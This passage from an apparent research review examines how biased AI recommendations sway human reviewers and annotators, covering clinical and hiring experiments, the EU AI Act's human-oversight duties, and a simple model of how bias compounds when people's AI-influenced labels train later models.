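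Without advice, participants showed no significant bias. With biased recommendations, the odds that they called the police were about 1.5 times as high for African-American men as for white men. The odds were also higher for Muslim men, by a factor of 1.5 among clinicians and 1.7 among other participants. Biased flags produced no significant disparity. In a rough test based on the published margins of error, flags clearly reduced the religious disparity compared with recommendations, but the reduction in the racial disparity could be due to chance.

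To find out whether flags made people more discerning, we also need to know how they responded to good advice. The table shows how much a suggestion of police or violence multiplied the odds that participants called the police.

| Advice | Clinicians | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation from the unbiased model | 2.74 | 2.87 |
| Recommendation from the biased model | 2.82 | 3.82 |
| Flag from the unbiased model | 1.57 | 1.18 |
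| Flag from the biased model | 0.87 | 0.99 |

A value of 1 means the advice had no effect. For example, if clinicians would otherwise call the police in 30% of cases, a value of 2.74 means the advice raises this to 54%, and a value of 1.57 means it raises this to 40%.

Neither model's flags significantly affected participants without clinical training. These participants avoided the bias by ignoring the system, so they would have done as well without it. Clinicians seem to have used the system better, giving some weight to the unbiased model's flags and none to the biased model's. By the same rough test, though, the difference between 1.57 and 0.87 is not quite statistically significant.

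Adam and colleagues offer a possible reason for the clinicians' behaviour. The biased model suggested calling the police more often overall, and clinicians may have thought it did so unreasonably often. If so, they noticed the high number of suggestions rather than a difference between groups. They might not have suspected a model that suggested the police more often for African-American men and less often for white men, with the usual total.

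A flag also reflects value judgements. *Owning Decisions* argues that descriptive systems don't provide neutral information, and that their built-in goals and values can conflict with those of the person who decides. Someone chose to have this model flag violence rather than, say, signs that a man was frightened or needed medication. Rewording the advice doesn't change that choice or remove any bias in the labels used to train the model to recognise violence.

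### What the law asks of reviewers

The European Union's AI Act will soon make review of this kind compulsory for many systems. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable these overseers to understand a system's limits, override its output and "remain aware" of automation bias. High-risk uses include hiring, education and criminal justice. The duties will start in December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others, after a postponement reported in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

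Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they see several problems with its approach. The Act requires the provider to make reviewers aware of automation bias, but the bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system and depends partly on how that organisation runs the work. The Act does require the user organisation to choose competent reviewers, though. It names no other psychological bias, although reviewers have others, including their own prejudices. The awareness duty is also hard to enforce, because proving that a reviewer relied too much on a system usually requires knowing what the right decision would have been.

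A more basic problem, the experiments suggest, is that awareness may not be enough. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, 85% of the warned participants and 81% of the unwarned said afterwards that they had noticed errors in the advice, but both groups had given the wrong answer to about a third of the images on which the AI was wrong. A provider could show that reviewers knew about the risk, and so perhaps satisfy the awareness duty, without improving their decisions.

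Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. If people can't reliably correct an algorithm, requiring someone to review it offers little protection, but makes it look safe enough to adopt and gives its makers and users someone else to blame when it does harm. Vicente and Matute likewise warn that unfounded faith in human oversight can reduce the accountability of developers, companies and government agencies.

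Much of the evidence on review, from the laboratory experiments to the Kentucky courts, supports the premise of this argument. The Danish recruiters and the child protection workers are counterexamples, but they suggest only that review can work in some places, not that a legal requirement would make it work elsewhere.

Defenders of human review reply that its failures are a reason to design it better. Wilson and colleagues oppose removing people from hiring decisions because people are flexible, accountable and capable of moral judgement. They want developers to evaluate the person and the system together, and employers to train reviewers to judge a system's performance as they use it. Adam and colleagues want hospitals to test several forms of advice before using a model. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards accompanying the AI Act refer to current research on automation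 bias, so that the duty of oversight keeps up with the evidence.

This reply answers Green only if the tests can show whether reviewers catch bias, and ordinary case files don't show which recommendations were biased. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that companies deliberately put errors into a system and tell reviewers which ones they missed. They propose this to keep people alert, but it would also measure discernment. An employer could plant recommendations with a known bias among sound ones, count how many of each kind reviewers override, and calculate their sensitivity before and after a change in training or design. Someone would have to correct the planted errors before they affected an applicant.

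Such a test would need about 360 planted biased recommendations before the change and another 360 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in the share that reviewers catch. A large company could spread these across its reviewers, but a small one would have to rely on tests by the provider. The test also covers only the biases that somebody thought to plant. If the reviewers fail, the employer has to correct the system or stop using it, because keeping it with the same reviewers would be an example of what Green describes.

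## Do biased systems bias the people who label and review?

If a reviewer misses a biased recommendation and the employer later trains a new system on the reviewer's decisions, the bias passes into the new system. The same can happen when annotators check a model's draft labels instead of labelling from scratch. This creates a feedback loop in which people's judgements train a model, the model's output influences later judgements, and those judgements train the next model. If bias grew with each round, a later model could become more biased than the people whose judgements trained the first one.

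Some feedback loops can bias data without changing anyone's judgement. The review *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that users can react only to items a system recommends. Adding those reactions to the training data makes the data more lopsided, and adding them to the test data makes the problem harder to see. The experiments below concern loops that work by changing people's judgement.

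### Errors that outlast the system

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making a system's errors after they stop using it. They used the same task as in their later research on warnings, with a simulated AI that misjudged every tissue image with one particular mix of dark and light cells. In the first experiment, with 169 students, the AI's advice roughly tripled errors on those images. In the next two, with 199 and 197 people recruited online, some participants used the AI and then worked alone. The table shows how often people misjudged the images on which the AI was wrong.

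| Experiment | Group | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | With AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Second | Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Third | With AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Third | Alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |

The bias also spread to new cases. In the part without AI, participants saw five images with equal numbers of dark and light cells. These images had no right answer, and the AI had never advised anyone on them. People who had used the AI classified 58% of these images in the direction of its bias in the second experiment and 74% in the third. People who had not used it classified 43% and 53% that way.

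Vicente and Matute suggest that people may have learned a new rule from the AI, or may have stopped looking closely and needed time to start again. The results for the evenly mixed images favour the first explanation, since inattention alone would not explain why people leaned in the same direction as the AI.

Participants who had first judged 40 images without the AI, nearly all correctly, followed its bad advice as often as beginners did (last row of the table). The researchers had expected this practice to protect people from the AI's bias.

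Both parts took place in one session, so the experiments can't show whether the bias lasts for days or months. The pair's later paper, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that a warning about errors can reduce the carry-over. It also cites a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues think the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria.

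### From a slight bias to a larger one

Vicente and Matute deliberately built the bias into their AI. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) started from a bias that people already had. Fifty participants each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. The researchers trained a neural network on the 5,000 answers, then had 50 new people do the task. They answered first, then saw the network's answer and could change their own.

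| Who judged | Sets called "more sad" |
|---|---|
| First group | 53.1% |
| Network trained on the first group's answers | 65.3% |
| New group, before they saw the network's answers | 49.9% |
| New group's first answers, while working with the network | 56.3% |
| The same, in the last 50 of 300 sets | 61.4% |

The last two rows count only the answers people gave before they saw the network's answer on that set, so they measure learning rather than copying. On the scale used for the review experiments, the network's influence on these answers was (56.3 − 49.9) / (65.3 − 49.9), or about 0.4. Glickman and Sharot describe this as an increase in people's initial bias. But the new group had almost no bias by the end of its practice, so it would be more accurate to say that the network introduced the bias.

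The network's bias was about five times that of the people whose answers it learned from, because those answers were also noisy, with only 63% correct. When Glickman and Sharot instead trained the network on correct labels with 3% switched to "more sad", its bias was 3 points, the same as in the labels. When they trained it on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", it called every set "more sad". Those labels were unrelated to the sets, so "more sad" was always the better guess.

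The formula for the filter's threshold gives the same result. With perfect labels, a model labels a set "sad" once the chance that it is sad reaches 50%. A 3-point bias lowers that threshold to 47% if the labels are otherwise accurate, but to about 38% if they are right only 63% of the time. Noise can therefore amplify even a slight bias, so making annotators more consistent should reduce the amplification, even if they stay just as biased.

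A chain made only of people did not amplify the bias. Fifty participants studied the first group's answers and then called 54.8% of sets sad. People who worked with those participants' answers showed no significant change. Part of the difference between working with the network and working with a person came from what people believed about their partner. They changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the network and 11% of disagreements with a person, but the latter rose to 32% when the researchers presented the human answers as an AI's.

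People also learn from accurate systems. In a second task, 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right. Working with an algorithm that overestimated this by 25 percentage points raised their estimates by about 2 points, and by about 5 in a follow-up where people used only that algorithm. Working with an accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The two algorithms had equally strong effects, but participants thought the biased one had influenced them less.

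Only the last of the main experiments concerned social groups. White men appeared in 85% of the pictures of a "financial manager" generated by Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. Participants chose which of six people, one of them a white man, was most likely to be a financial manager. After seeing the generated pictures, three at a time for a second and a half, they chose the white man 38% of the time, up from 32%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, the share hardly changed. The effect was modest, and nobody tested how long it lasted. The question has no definite right answer, although white men make up well under 85% of financial managers in the US and Britain.

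### Checking a model's suggestions

Labelling projects have a strong reason to let a language model answer before people do, because it can save time. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025), experts extracted details of events from news reports with a model's help. The model was not good enough to do the work alone, but the experts adopted 60% of its answers and spent 25% less time on the extraction.

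Showing annotators a model's suggestions looks like a worse trade-off when the labels are subjective. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked crowdworkers to tag 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination with 20 themes. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some annotators saw tags suggested by GPT-4, and others worked without help.

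| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GPT-4's tags that a majority also gave | 40% | 81–87% |
| Excerpts tagged "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |
| GPT-4's F1 score when judged by these labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

The AI's suggestions led a majority of annotators to apply roughly 70–80% of the tags that a majority would otherwise have left out. Knowing that the tags came from an AI made little difference. Annotators felt more confident with the suggestions but did not work faster. Schroeder and colleagues note that an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were may account for the added time.

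GPT-4's F1 score rose although its tags were the same in both columns, because the assisted labels used as the answer key were closer to those tags. This is the problem of tests that share the bias, and here the model itself is the source. Some of the added tags may have been correct ones that unaided annotators missed, but the study had no expert answers to check them against. Still, anyone who used the assisted labels to find out why New Yorkers got vaccinated would have reached a different conclusion about the role of data than someone who used the unaided labels.

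Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, why can’t anyone afford a house?*, found a similar shift with the same annotators in both conditions. The annotators labelled one set of comments about the housing market unaided, then another set with a language model's draft labels. They agreed much more in the second round, and the mix of their labels changed in ways that the mix of the model's own labels did not. Practice could have contributed to the higher agreement, because the unaided round came first.

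Two other projects found less to worry about. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), which built a hate speech dataset, had its annotators label 500 new items without the usual hints from a model. Their agreement was 0.57, compared with 0.59 with hints, and the paper concludes that the hints had a negligible influence. But agreement between annotators is an indirect measure of that influence, and a direct test would compare how often their labels matched the model's with and without hints. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo measured the labels themselves in a pilot study of 18 people marking events in videos. Suggestions made them more consistent and 23% faster, without moving their labels far from the human consensus. With so few annotators, the study could have missed a subtler shift.

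### Who catches a wrong suggestion

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, looked at what makes people accept or correct a suggested label. Their 2,784 participants checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. Each person saw ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, in which four suggestions were wrong and three were right. They varied three things at random:

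- Some participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and others only had to reject it.
- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- Half of the participants could win a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%.

Early errors did not make people more careful later, and the bonus made no meaningful difference. Having to enter the right figure led people to reject fewer suggestions. They missed more errors but also overturned fewer correct figures, so their accuracy was no lower (68%, compared with 66% for those who only had to reject). Beck and colleagues suggest having different people report errors and correct them, so that the extra work doesn't discourage reporting. Their results leave it unclear whether this would produce better labels.

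Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. Sceptics caught more errors, though they also rejected more correct figures. These results don't show that a project should hire sceptics, because more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, which favoured people who tended to reject them. With a model that is right nine times out of ten, the same habit could lower accuracy. The researchers also didn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about these people may explain the difference.

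How often participants corrected an error also depended heavily on its type. They corrected 82% of mistyped figures, but only 31% of errors they couldn't recognise without understanding the labelling rules. A draft label that treats a dialect as abusive is more like the second type, because it doesn't look wrong to someone who doesn't know the dialect. Beck and colleagues did not test labels like this, and had no group that worked without suggestions.

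Some recent projects design the task to limit copying. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a system for testing AI applications, shows reviewers a language model's label but makes them select one themselves instead of clicking "approve". Their labels are then used to calibrate automated judges, so the model's influence on reviewers can feed back into other models. This safeguard is probably weak, since many of Schroeder and colleagues' annotators also had to select every tag themselves. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) reveals the model's answer only after annotators have given their own, which prevents direct copying but still helps them notice what they overlooked. It may not stop them from gradually learning the model's biases, because Glickman and Sharot's participants also answered first.

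### How far the bias can grow

Copying a label is an extreme case of following advice, so the formula for reviewers also describes the loop. Suppose annotators' own bias against a group is *h* points, a share *c* of new labels copies the model, and each model multiplies the bias in its training labels by *m*. Then

bias in new labels = (1 − c) × h + c × m × bias in old labels

Take h = 5, c = 0.5 and m = 1.2. The first labels come from people alone and have a bias of 5 points, so the first model has a bias of 6. Half of the next labels copy it, which gives 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 6 = 5.5 points. Later rounds give 5.8 and then 5.98, and the bias settles where the old and new labels are equally biased:

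final bias in labels = (1 − c) × h / (1 − c × m)

This is 2.5 / 0.4 = 6.25 points. The table shows what happens when one of the numbers changes.

| | People's own bias | Labels copied | Multiplier | Final bias in labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 5 | 50% | 1.2 | 6.25 |
| Less biased people | 2.5 | 50% | 1.2 | 3.13 |
| Less copying | 5 | 25% | 1.2 | 5.36 |
| No copying | 5 | 0% | 1.2 | 5.00 |
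| More copying | 5 | 75% | 1.2 | 12.50 |
| Corrected model | 5 | 50% | 0.5 | 3.33 |

Halving people's own bias halves the total bias, whatever the other numbers are. Less copying can remove only the 1.25 points that the loop added, because the other 5 were there from the start. But when people copy most of the labels, the loop adds more bias than people started with. If c × m reached 1, the bias would keep growing until it hit some limit, such as every post from the group being labelled abusive.

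In the last row, developers correct each model so that it has only half the bias of its training labels. Copying the model then makes new labels less biased than those annotators would produce alone, so discouraging copying would increase bias.

There is little evidence for these numbers. The multiplier of 1.2 is invented. In Glickman and Sharot's face experiment, the multiplier was 1 with accurate labels, about 5 with people's answers and about 17 with random labels. The copying rate of a half is lower than the 70–80% implied by Schroeder and colleagues' results, but those results come from majority votes, which can exaggerate how often individuals copy.

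The formula also assumes that people copy labels about every group equally often, that each model learns only from the newest labels, and that *h* never changes. Keeping old labels in the training data would slow the growth. The experiments on learning suggest that the last assumption is too optimistic, since people who work with a biased model can become more biased themselves. Even the labels they don't copy would then get worse.

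None of these experiments ran the loop more than once. Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on the new group's answers, and Schroeder and colleagues did not train a model on the assisted labels. The experiments also did not measure whether differences in a model's errors between groups grow from one version to the next.
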